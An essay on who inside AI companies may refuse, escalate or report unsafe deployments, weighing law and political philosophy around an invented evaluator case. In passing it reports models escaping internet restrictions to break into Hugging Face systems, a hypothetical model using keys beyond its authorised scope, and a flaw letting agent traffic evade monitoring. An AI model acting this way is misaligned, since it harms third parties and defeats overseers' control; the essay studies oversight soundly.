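# Who may refuse or report unsafe AI deployments inside the companies that build AI

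## What refusing, escalating and reporting mean inside an AI developer

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and test general-purpose AI models, then deploy them, either by releasing them to customers or by using them inside the company. The people who run the tests may find out that a model is unsafe well before any customer, journalist or regulator hears of it. If they think a deployment should not go ahead, they can refuse, escalate or report. Refusing means declining work that they believe would contribute to the deployment. Escalating means taking the concern to someone higher in the company, up to the board of directors. Reporting means disclosing it to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, an assessor or the public.

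Disagreements of this kind now arise at the largest developers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how widely their colleagues share this view. But if even some of them are right about a particular model, it matters what they are allowed to do about it, and whether they must act alone or can rely on a body such as a board, a union or a works council (an elected employee body with legal rights to information or consultation).

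### Three acts and the rules they need

Suppose an engineer is asked to connect a new model to the company's code and declines because the safety tests are unfinished. She discloses no confidential information, and nobody has to read a complaint. The company loses her work on that task and can usually find someone else to do it. A rule on refusal therefore has to specify how strong her reasons must be, whether the company may penalise her, and whether the work waits in the meantime.

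Escalation raises a different problem, which is who receives the concern. If a manager overrules a safety researcher, who then writes to the company's senior lawyers, confidentiality hardly matters because the information stays inside the company. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from December 2025, OpenAI's channels for concerns ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. A rule on escalation has to name a recipient who is independent of the original decision, and it should probably require that recipient to answer.

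An employee who sends test logs to a regulator moves information out of the company, which may have a legitimate interest in keeping it in. Transformer notes that executives worry staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Rules on reporting therefore tend to be the most detailed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, finds that existing protections usually apply only if the disclosure concerns a qualifying topic and the person follows an established procedure for making it.

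"Whistleblowing" commonly covers both escalation and reporting but often leaves out refusal. Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct or other wrongdoing within an organisation. (Retaliation means any penalty the company imposes because someone refused, escalated or reported, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of equity.) An engineer who quietly declines a task has not reported anything, so a law that defines whistleblower protections this way might not protect her.

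### What it means to have standing

A person or body has standing when it holds a recognised position from which to refuse, escalate or report. Standing can mean permission to act, protection against punishment, or power to stop the deployment. People can easily argue for one of these and wrongly assume that it includes the others.

A permission makes the act legitimate. For instance, a company policy might allow any employee to write to the board's safety committee without breaching discipline. A protection forbids retaliation against an employee who has acted, or compensates the employee for it. Because legal claims take time, the compensation may arrive long after the model has gone into use. A power to stop prevents a deployment from starting or continuing while the holder objects.

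The passage of Microsoft's safety framework that appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) allows employees to raise concerns about the framework and its implementation through existing channels "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". It does not give them the power to stop anything. An employee could report a concern and be protected from retaliation, and the deployment might still proceed on schedule.

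The reverse can happen too. A head of safety whose signature is required for every launch can stop one, but if the chief executive can replace him the next morning, that power may last only about a day.

### Who is inside and what they can see

People inside an AI developer differ widely in what they know and what they can decide. The details vary by company, but a typical arrangement looks like this.

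| Who | What they usually see | What they can usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The code, training runs and tools they work on | How to do their own tasks, seldom whether a model goes into use |
| Safety staff | Test results, logs of model behaviour, incident records | What to test and recommend; at some companies, whether to sign off |
| Contractors | The part of the data or testing that their contract covers | Little beyond their own work |
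| Executives | Summaries from every team, commercial plans | Whether and when to deploy |
| Directors | What executives put before the board, plus what they ask for | Who runs the company and, by majority vote, whether a deployment proceeds |
| Staff representatives | What law or an agreement obliges the company to tell them | In some countries, whether to consent to certain changes at work |
| Admitted assessors | Systems, staff and documents within an agreed scope | What to conclude and, if the agreement allows, what to publish |

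Those near the top of the table have most of the detailed knowledge, but executives and directors have most of the authority. For example, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee which, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Directors like these will know about a worrying test result only if somebody tells them.

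Employees can also hold a little authority as shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before offering shares to the public, provides for a special class of stock that gives employees other than the founders votes on certain limited matters. An independent trust elects and removes most of the board's directors. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule that trust. If so, employees share a real collective power over who governs the company, but it gives them no say over any particular model.

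Admitted assessors, the newest group, belong to outside organisations, so telling them about a concern counts as reporting even though the company has invited them in. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that METR found, in which changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring missed it entirely. Assessors do not always get this much access. When METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating an incident, they could not query the model involved.

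Assessors cannot halt a deployment either. Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee be accountable for the company's response to the assessors' findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, they would add a government body as a last resort for particularly serious cases. They also suggest that the contract between assessor and developer could preserve whatever whistleblowing rights the assessor has.

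How much an outside assessor learns depends partly on what staff feel safe saying. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees with confidentiality agreements might worry about breaching them by talking to a reviewer. Its proposed remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, and a clear explanation from management of what the agreements cover.

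### The position where no special rule applies

American employment law starts from the at-will rule, under which an employer may dismiss an employee for any reason the law does not forbid. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) lets either side end a job with no specified term by giving notice to the other.

CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* advises Californian employers that relying on at-will status alone gives no protection against most wrongful-termination lawsuits or charges of retaliation. Whether a dismissal is lawful therefore depends largely on whether some law forbids the reason for it, which is often unclear when the reason involves unsafe AI. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many existing protections focus on violations of the law, while a company that releases a model without following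 its own safety policy may have violated none. California's SB 53 and the other American laws and bills change this starting point for some employees.

Equity makes dismissal more expensive for employees. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar rights that vest over several years, and employees who leave usually forfeit whatever hasn't vested. Someone with a four-year grant in equal yearly instalments who loses her job after the first year keeps a quarter of it. The prospect of that loss can deter staff from speaking up even if nobody threatens them. Most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed, according to Transformer, which doubts that the company's published policy reassures them enough to speak.

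Employees commonly sign confidentiality agreements, and trade-secret law separately protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it. Test results from an unreleased model can easily fall under both, so an employee who gives them to a journalist risks claims for breach of contract and misuse of a trade secret. Some contracts, including OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024, have also restricted criticism by former employees. The dispute over those agreements led to OpenAI's later reporting policies.

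Secrecy is also the main reason to want insiders to speak. The most important argument for whistleblowing in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is that intellectual property protections often hide crucial information about AI systems from outsiders. When that information is harder to get elsewhere, an insider's disclosure is more valuable to the public and quite possibly more damaging to the insider.

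In Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, a company's board of directors has legal authority over its business and can overrule or replace its executives. The board acts by majority, so a single director cannot do this alone. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Safety concerns clearly fall within that duty, but the duty does not by itself ensure that directors see test results, and an ordinary employee has no general right to be heard by the board.

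### Why internal use makes insiders more important

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is working and producing value, and it may have fewer restrictions than a released product. For research, developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which they design to comply with any request. An internal research system might also read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, whereas an outside customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers.

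When a company releases a product, users complain, researchers run their own tests, journalists write about failures and rivals look for weaknesses. None of these people can examine an internal system. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or how a company uses them, and must depend on what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

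*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites mounting evidence that companies already use models internally, sometimes for a long time before release, and may have strong incentives to keep their most advanced future systems internal permanently. By November 2026, according to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating that option as a safety measure. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

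An incident in July 2026 is good evidence for the spokesperson's point. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As an outsider, Hugging Face had a chance to notice the problem only because the models had attacked it. A colleague who spots the same tendency in a test log can raise it before anyone is harmed.

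Past cases also suggest that reports come mainly from insiders. In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing. Thirty cases are too few for a precise rate, and they don't show how many people knew of wrongdoing but didn't report it. But when only employees, contractors and a few assessors can observe a model, it is hard to see who else would come forward.

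### An evaluator's case

In this invented case, a safety evaluator at a large AI developer in California is testing a model that will write and run code for the company's research teams. The company plans to start using it internally next week. The model's authorised scope (the tasks and systems the company has approved it for) excludes other teams' passwords and access keys. In 9 of 150 test runs, the model finds such keys and uses them.

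Her manager reads the logs and decides to proceed. He thinks a quirk of the test environment explains most of the nine runs and that the company's monitoring would catch the rest, and he may be right. A contractor who helped build the tests and a colleague in the company's EU office share the evaluator's view, and nobody has told the board.

The evaluator works at will, has signed a confidentiality agreement and holds shares that have not yet vested. If she refuses to prepare the model for use, her manager can give the work to someone else and keep the same date. She can escalate by writing to the directors, but without a special rule or company policy, they need not reply by next week, and she has no assurance of keeping her job if her manager resents it. If she reports by sending the logs to a newspaper, she discloses confidential material about a decision that may be entirely lawful. Sending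 them to a regulator might be safer, depending on whether the statutes cover her and the subject of her report.

The contractor has seen the same logs. The company can decline to renew his contract without dismissing anyone, and Bommasani and colleagues treat whether to protect contractors as a central question for AI whistleblower law. The colleague in the EU works under different employment law and reporting rules, so the same message from her could have different legal consequences. The directors have the authority to halt the deployment, but they do not yet know that anyone has objected to it.

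## Whether private persons or only official bodies may resist authority

Political thinkers have long asked whether someone in the evaluator's position may act on her own judgement, or only through people whose office entitles them to act. Protestant writers took up the question in the sixteenth century, when Catholic kings were persecuting their fellow believers. The most influential of them held that a private person could not take up arms against a ruler, but that certain officials under the ruler, whom historians call lesser magistrates, could do so and were sometimes obliged to.

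These writers had to work out who may judge that an authority has gone wrong, and that part of their argument applies fairly well to companies. They were thinking of armies and city walls, though, which have no counterpart in a dispute over an AI model.

### Calvin, Beza and the lesser magistrates

John Calvin, who led the Reformed church in Geneva, closed his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* (final Latin edition, 1559) with a chapter on civil government. He argues that God gives every ruler his power, including the worst ones. His main evidence is the prophet Jeremiah's order that the nations serve Nebuchadnezzar, a brutal conqueror. Calvin accepts that rulers owe duties to their subjects, but he holds that subjects still owe duties to rulers who fail in theirs, just as children do to harsh parents. If a public rule needs correcting, he says, private people should leave that to the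 magistrate.

Near the end Calvin adds that he has been speaking only of private men. Some states have appointed magistrates to restrain kings, such as the ephors of Sparta and the tribunes of Rome, and he thinks the assemblies of the three estates (clergy, nobles and commoners) perhaps play this part in the kingdoms of his time. He thinks these magistrates have a duty to oppose a tyrant, and that if they look away, they betray the people whose liberty God appointed them to guard.

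Calvin gives private people no right to resist, but he would still let any of them refuse a wicked order and report a wrong to a magistrate. They must disobey any order that conflicts with God's commands, and he blames the Israelites who worshipped a golden calf because their king told them to. They may also ask a public authority for help. Calvin defends going to court, cites Paul's appeal from a Roman governor to Caesar, and approves of an accuser who wants to protect the public rather than take revenge.

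Beza, Calvin's successor in Geneva, turned Calvin's few lines into a theory in *The Rights of Magistrates over their Subjects* (1574). He wrote it two years after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of French Protestants. He argued that private citizens may emigrate or endure tyranny, provided they do not become its instruments. Lower magistrates, such as provincial governors and mayors, may use force to protect the people in their care. The Estates, the assembly that represents the realm, may go further and depose the ruler.

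Beza also asks when refusing is enough. The Roman jurist Papinian let the emperor Caracalla kill him rather than defend Caracalla's murder of his own brother, and Beza thinks Papinian did his whole duty by refusing. But if a ruler forbids something that God commands, such as helping people in danger, the subject must do it anyway, as far as his position allows. On this view, the evaluator could satisfy one duty by declining to prepare the model and still have another duty to the people it might harm.

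If the ruler prevents the Estates from meeting, Beza tells private citizens to go to the lower magistrates and take them to task about their duty. This closely resembles escalation, because the citizen leaves stopping the tyrant to those with the authority to do it, but can make it harder for them to claim that nobody told them.

### The people as a body and the people one by one

*Vindiciae contra tyrannos* (1579) explains why office should make such a difference. Its author used the name Stephanus Junius Brutus, and scholars usually attribute the book to Philippe Duplessis-Mornay, Hubert Languet or both. According to Brutus, the people as a whole stand above the king, but each individual stands below him. The people made him king together, under an agreement to obey him while he governs justly. An individual cannot depose him, because no individual made him king.

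The people can rarely assemble, so their officers enforce the agreement for them. Brutus compares this to guardianship, in which a child may own an estate but only the guardian can sue over it.

But an officer need not wait for the others. In Brutus's example, a ship is heading for a rock while its pilot is drunk and most of the other officers are asleep. Brutus thinks the one officer who is awake should take over and, if nothing else works, tie the pilot up. The officers have all sworn to protect the ship, and one man's broken oath does not cancel another's. How much an officer may do depends on how much his office covers. A marshal may free the whole kingdom, whereas a mayor may only drive the tyrant out of his own town. If even one magistrate leads, private people should join him. If none does, they must endure, pray or emigrate, and anyone who draws a sword without a magistrate's command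 is seditious, "although the cause seem never so just".

A company director has less freedom to act alone than Brutus's officer. A director who notices a danger that the rest of the board overlooks can warn them, but usually cannot take control without a majority.

### What office is supposed to add

Much of the case for letting only officials resist is that it preserves order. Beza considers the objection that his theory would invite conspiracy by letting any subordinate declare the king a public enemy. He answers that even magistrates may resist only when the tyranny is open and the ruler will not listen to any warning. Letting every engineer halt any launch would raise the same worry at a company.

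Officials also have a mandate to act, because they have sworn an oath to protect the people in their charge, which nobody has asked a private citizen to do. They are accountable if they fail to act. Brutus notes that when one guardian embezzles a child's money, the others are held responsible if they could have noticed and did not. The evaluator may well feel responsible for the whole company's decision, but nobody holds her responsible for it in this way.

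The sixteenth-century writers also thought private people were likely to know too little. Beza tells them not to inquire too closely into doubtful matters beyond their understanding, though he says someone with a troubled conscience should examine an order discreetly. Brutus fears people who mistake their ambition for a divine calling, and he mentions the Anabaptists of Münster, who followed self-declared prophets in the 1530s and came to ruin. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a person from a genuine deliverer.

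At an AI company this argument often favors the evaluator, because she has read the logs and the directors have not. She may still be missing something important, such as how well the monitoring works. Her knowledge is a strong reason for the directors to hear her, but a weaker reason to let her decide alone. Her case is also less clear than the one these writers had in mind. Beza's tyrant is "manifest", meaning that hardly anyone doubts what he is doing, whereas two honest people can read the same logs, with nine bad runs out of 150, and disagree.

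### Hobbes against private judges and lesser magistrates

Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher who wrote in the wake of a civil war, thought resistance by either private persons or official bodies would destroy a state. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines people escaping violent disorder by authorising one sovereign, a person or an assembly, to act for them all. They make this agreement with one another, not with the sovereign, so the sovereign cannot break it. If some subjects claimed a breach and others denied it, no judge could settle the dispute and they would return to fighting.

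His chapter *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth* attacks the doctrine that every private man is a judge of good and evil actions. An appeal to conscience does not help, because Hobbes thinks that a person's conscience is simply his judgement and can be just as mistaken. People who live under laws have already agreed to let the law serve as their public conscience. (He allows private judgement where the law does not settle the matter, which would cover a good deal of AI development at present.)

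On this view, lesser magistrates may not resist either, because anyone with the power to judge and punish the sovereign has become a new sovereign, who would need a judge in turn, and so on without end. The same regress can appear in a company. If a safety committee can overrule the chief executive, somebody will ask who can overrule the committee. But the regress shows only that checking has to end somewhere, not that it should end with the chief executive, and a company's disputes can end in a court.

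Even so, Hobbes leaves some room to refuse. A subject who lets the sovereign kill him has not thereby promised to kill himself, or anyone else, on command. He may also refuse other dangerous or dishonourable orders, unless refusing would defeat the purpose for which people set up the sovereign. A man ordered to fight may therefore decline if he supplies a capable soldier in his place.

Under this test, an engineer is freest to refuse to connect a model to the company's code when a colleague can easily do it instead. That is also when her refusal is least likely to affect the deployment, so the liberty Hobbes allows lets her avoid taking part but does little for anyone else.

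### Locke's reply and its limits

In the *Second Treatise on Civil Government* (1689), Locke treats political power as a trust. A ruler becomes a tyrant when he uses power beyond his right and for his own advantage. Locke says the people should judge whether he has done so, because those who appoint a trustee should decide whether he has kept the trust. If the ruler refuses their verdict and no judge on earth can settle the dispute, each person must judge for himself whether to "appeal to heaven", meaning to resist by force and leave God to decide who was right.

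Hobbes would expect resistance by private persons to produce permanent war. But the *Second Treatise* distinguishes the end of a government from the end of the society under it. The agreement that makes people one community can survive the fall of their rulers, so removing a ruler need not return everyone to violent disorder.

Locke also doubts that people would often use the right to resist. One person with a grievance is almost sure to lose, and others will not join him unless they think they are in danger too. People put up with a great deal from a government they are used to, and they usually resist only after a long series of abuses that all tend the same way. Locke compares them to passengers whose captain keeps turning back towards Algiers, where they would become slaves. Bad weather might explain one change of course, but they eventually work out where he is taking them. A ruler who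 knows that his subjects may resist also has a reason to behave better.

Locke's reassurance that private resistance will rarely cause disorder depends partly on individuals being weak, which is not always true at an AI company. An engineer who writes a letter or declines a task has to persuade other people before much happens, so the reassurance applies to her. One who copies confidential files to a public website, or secretly disables a system, needs no followers. Locke also expected people to put up with a long series of abuses before resisting. If a single deployment could do serious harm, waiting that long would mean acting after the harm.

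Locke says he may kill a robber who threatens him with a sword on the highway, even if he is carrying almost no money. He may not kill a man who refuses to return £100 left in his care, because a court can recover the money later but could not restore Locke's life. Individual judgement therefore has its strongest claim when a harm is irreversible and the law would come too late. The evaluator's case meets part of this condition, because the company plans to use the model next week and no court is likely to rule by then. But the robber's threat is certain and immediate, whereas she is predicting harm to others from a small number of tests.

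### Authority inside a company

Michael Walzer extended this dispute to companies in his essay "Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority" (1970). He points out that corporate officials make rules and punish people who break them, backed by the state's police and courts. Most of the people they govern had no part in choosing them. His main example is the sit-down strike of 1936–37 at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, in which workers occupied the plants until the company recognised their union. The strikers broke the law by staying, but they were opposing the company and not trying to overthrow the government. Walzer concludes that citizens of a democracy can owe obedience to the state without owing the same obedience to a company that the state allows to be run undemocratically, and that limited disobedience against such a company can be justified.

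In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders backed by penalties. The government is private if the people under it have no say in how it runs and it does not have to answer to them. Most American workplaces fit this description. Her remedies are the ability to leave, the rule of law, basic rights that managers cannot override, and a voice in decisions. She argues that workers need a greater voice.

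Walzer and Anderson mostly address what companies do to their own workers, while the evaluator is worried about what they do to other people. A company where every employee had a vote would resolve much of Anderson's complaint, but its staff might still vote to deploy an unsafe model, particularly if the deployment would raise the value of their shares. A case for workplace democracy is therefore only part of a case for letting staff stop a deployment.

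### Where a company differs from a kingdom

Talk of tyranny can still apply to a company whose employees are free to resign. Beza and Brutus wrote about tyrants knowing that subjects could leave, and recommended leaving. Anderson compares the argument that resignation rules out tyranny to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. Resigning is much easier than exile, even for someone who forfeits unvested shares, and this weakens an employee's complaint on her own behalf. But resigning does very little for third parties, because the company can still deploy the model after an evaluator leaves, with one fewer person who understands the logs.

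The state's authority over the company makes a bigger difference. Calvin and Hobbes wrote about rulers with no superior on earth, while a chief executive has several. Beza says that someone wronged by an official who has a superior should take the complaint to that superior through the courts. Even Hobbes distinguishes sovereign assemblies from the lesser bodies under them. In his chapter on such bodies, he says a member may openly protest against a decision and have his dissent recorded, because otherwise he might share responsibility for other people's debts or crimes.

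The old writers give fairly broad support to objecting inside a company and reporting to a public authority. They give much less support to an employee who sabotages a launch, which is the closest thing at a company to armed resistance. This distinction assumes that some authority can hear the complaint. If a dangerous deployment breaks no law and no regulator has the power to act, the evaluator is closer to Locke's subject, who has nobody to appeal to.

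The analogy is probably weakest when it treats directors as lesser magistrates. Brutus distinguishes the officers of the king from the officers of the kingdom. The king's officers are stewards whom he appoints and can dismiss at will, while the officers of the kingdom receive their authority from the people's assembly, and only the assembly can revoke it. By this test, a head of safety whom the chief executive can dismiss is a steward, whatever the title.

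Directors come closer to Brutus's officers, since they can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried to use its authority against its chief executive in November 2023. But in an ordinary company shareholders elect the directors, often from candidates the existing board has proposed, so their mandate comes from investors and not from the people a model might harm. Anthropic has tried to loosen this tie to investors by having a trust elect most of its board. A works council is closer still in one respect, because employees elect it and managers cannot simply replace its members, but the public does not elect it either. For people outside the company, the nearest thing to a lesser magistrate is a regulator who answers to an elected government.

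### Is the engineer a conscientious refuser or a civil disobedient?

The philosopher John Rawls's distinction between civil disobedience and conscientious refusal, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), helps in thinking about an engineer who declines a task. He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. It is political because the person appeals to principles of justice that most citizens share. Conscientious refusal is non-compliance with a more or less direct legal order. A pacifist who will not serve in the army may have religious reasons that few others accept, and he need not be trying to convert anyone. Rawls assumes that the authorities know about the refusal, and he calls a hidden refusal evasion.

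An engineer who tells her manager that she will not follow a direct instruction to connect the model, and does nothing more, most resembles the conscientious refuser, though she disobeys an employer and probably breaks no law. If she and forty colleagues announced that none of them would work on the model until the company finished its tests, they would be closer to civil disobedience, since they would be trying to change the decision. An employee who published confidential logs under her own name to win over the public would be closer still, while one who committed sabotage in secret would fit neither category.

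Someone who refuses asks only for an exemption, so her reasons may not need to convince her manager. A state can likewise excuse a sincere pacifist without agreeing with him about war. Rawls sets a higher bar for civil disobedience. The injustice should be clear and serious, and people should normally have tried the ordinary channels first. They should also accept the legal consequences, to show that they are sincere and still respect the law in general.

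That last condition is hard to reconcile with whistleblower protection, which is meant to spare people the consequences of reporting. But an employee who sends test logs to a regulator as a statute authorises is not disobeying the law, so she should not have to lose her job to prove her sincerity.

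## When one insider's judgement is enough to act on

Even when the law lets an employee report, she must decide how sure she needs to be first. The evaluator has nine bad runs out of 150, and her manager reads them differently. She may delay a useful model if she speaks up and is wrong, but people may get hurt if she is right and stays quiet. Business ethicists have tried to define what one person needs to know before acting, but their answers have different implications when many colleagues can apply the same test.

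### De George's conditions

The standard answer comes from Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, whom Lee (2006) quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. De George holds that an engineer may go public about an unsafe product if it will do "serious and considerable" harm, she has told her superiors, and she has then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that could convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

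De George sets stricter conditions for the duty partly because whistleblowers suffer for reporting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* connects his view to the rule that nobody has to make huge personal sacrifices for other people's interests. Its example is Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator. The company's lawyers pursued him and his family, costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

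De George wrote about a product that will do harm, but the evaluator has found only a risk of harm. A restatement in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* fits her case better. It requires evidence that would persuade an impartial observer, and good reason to expect that speaking out will "(probably)" avert the harm without too great a loss. Under this version, she can try to prove how probable the harm is.

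Nine runs in 150 is 6%. If the runs are independent, the true rate plausibly lies between about 3% and 11%, so an impartial observer should accept that the model sometimes uses keys outside its authorised scope, at least in testing. The observer might not accept that it would do so in real use. If a quirk of the test environment caused the behaviour, as her manager thinks, it could have affected every run, and another thousand runs in the same environment wouldn't settle whether the model would behave this way in real use.

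She therefore probably has no duty to go public under De George's conditions. She may be permitted to once she has written to the board, if the harm she fears is serious enough. De George would require her to exhaust every internal channel first, which she can hardly do in a week. TU Delft requires only the internal steps that are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. Here that could mean one message to the directors naming the launch date.

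De George requires convincing evidence for a duty to blow the whistle, but not for permission to do so. An employee who sincerely fears a disaster on thin evidence could therefore meet his conditions for permission. That may be tolerable when one engineer relies on the permission, but it is more worrying when hundreds of people could.

### Davis and complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argues that the standard theory fits real whistleblowers so badly that the exceptions "seem to swamp the rule". Whistleblowers often suffer badly and fail to prevent the harm, and some expose wrongs that threaten nobody's safety. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster, too late to save the space shuttle's crew. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misread it, or misread the cases. They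 could add that testimony about one launch may make the next one safer.

Davis bases the duty to blow the whistle on complicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an employee has this duty when she believes that her company is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. She speaks mainly to stop taking part in the wrong, whether or not she can prevent it.

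Davis's theory handles probable harm better in one way. Exposing people to an unreasonable risk can be wrong even if nobody is hurt, as when someone drives home drunk without hitting anyone. The evaluator has to show only that using the model next week, on this evidence, would be seriously wrong, not that it will cause damage. But an honest manager who misjudges ambiguous logs has hardly done something seriously wrong. Her case would be much stronger if he had hidden the logs from the board. The theory therefore gives clearer guidance about concealment and recklessness than about disagreements between two competent people over how likely harm is.

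Davis's account also gives the duty to different people than De George's does. The evaluator and the contractor produced tests that the company will cite when it approves the model, so their work contributes to the decision. An engineer on another team who finds the logs by accident has contributed nothing, so Davis gives her no duty, though De George might. Davis's account also covers only current insiders, which many philosophers find odd because it would exclude Edward Snowden. It would also exclude a researcher who resigns in protest and speaks the next day.

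### Leaving, speaking and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes what people do when their organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he calls exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he calls voice. Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work. Escalating and reporting are forms of voice, and resigning is exit. Refusing a task falls between the two, because the engineer withdraws from the work but stays to argue.

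Many business ethicists treat whistleblowing as a breach of loyalty that needs an excuse. Others answer that a job is an exchange of money for labour and creates no duty of loyalty. Hirschman uses "loyalty" differently, to mean an attachment that makes people try to change an organisation before they leave it. In that sense, an employee who spends weeks trying to get a launch postponed may be more loyal than one who quietly takes another job.

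Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. When a worried researcher resigns from an AI company, the remaining staff are, on average, less worried than before. Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. American officials who opposed the Vietnam War remained in government, telling themselves they could do more good inside, and never used their strongest threat, which was to resign publicly. Unvested shares weaken the same threat at an AI company, because executives know how much money an employee would lose by resigning.

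### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to show that well-meaning people who can each act alone will act too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The most pessimistic member decides when anyone can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can, and as each insider could with an individual right to halt a deployment.

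If each of N people has an independent chance p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one mistaken act is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at an AI company. Suppose any of 200 employees can halt a deployment, the model is safe, and each employee has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that all 200 judge correctly is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so somebody halts the safe model about 87% of the time. If a board of seven decides by majority vote instead, and each director is wrong 20% of the time, the board halts the safe model only about 3% of the time, because at least four directors have to be wrong at once. The board does far better even though each director is much less reliable than each employee.

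Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should become more reluctant to act. Each should ask what she would believe if everyone else had decided against acting. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever she estimates that the benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should go ahead only if her estimate is at least as large as the typical error. The evaluator could reason in the same way about her colleagues' silence, but their silence is evidence only if they have seen the logs and feel free to speak.

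Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing institutions or a majority vote, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". They admit that history makes this uncomfortable, since most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, makes the same objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have favoured Ellsberg. They also concede that deferring more could make matters worse where something else already discourages people from acting alone. Fear of dismissal is one likely deterrent.

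### When a majority misses a real danger

A director who is wrong only 20% of the time has presumably seen the evidence. If the model is dangerous but the directors have read only an executive's summary, each might have just a 30% chance of recognising the danger. At least four of the seven would then recognise it only about 13% of the time, so the board would miss it about 87% of the time. A majority vote is more reliable than a single director when each director is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable when each is more likely to be wrong.

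Employees do much better at noticing danger. If 200 of them each have a 10% chance of noticing it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. But this assumes that all 200 are in a position to notice. In the evaluator's case, perhaps four people have read the logs, and the chance that all four miss the danger is about 66%. A company that restricts access to test results therefore gives up most of the advantage of having a large staff.

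Both calculations also assume that people make their mistakes independently, which is only partly true in real companies. If all 200 employees rely on the same test and share one judgement, the chance of a false alarm falls from 87% to 1%, but the chance that they all miss a real danger rises from almost nothing to 90%. A board whose members all believe the same misleading summary is no better than one director, so its error rate rises from 3% to 20%.

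A shared financial interest biases everyone in the same direction. If the directors own shares that would gain from the launch, and this lowers each one's chance of recognising the danger from 30% to 20%, the chance that a majority recognises it drops from 13% to 3%. Adding more directors with the same interest would lower it further. Bostrom and colleagues note that voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Employees with shares have a similar conflict of interest. A vote among current staff also leaves out anyone who has already resigned because the work seemed too dangerous.

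### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on fraud gives some idea of whether insiders speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed it. In the Enron case they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

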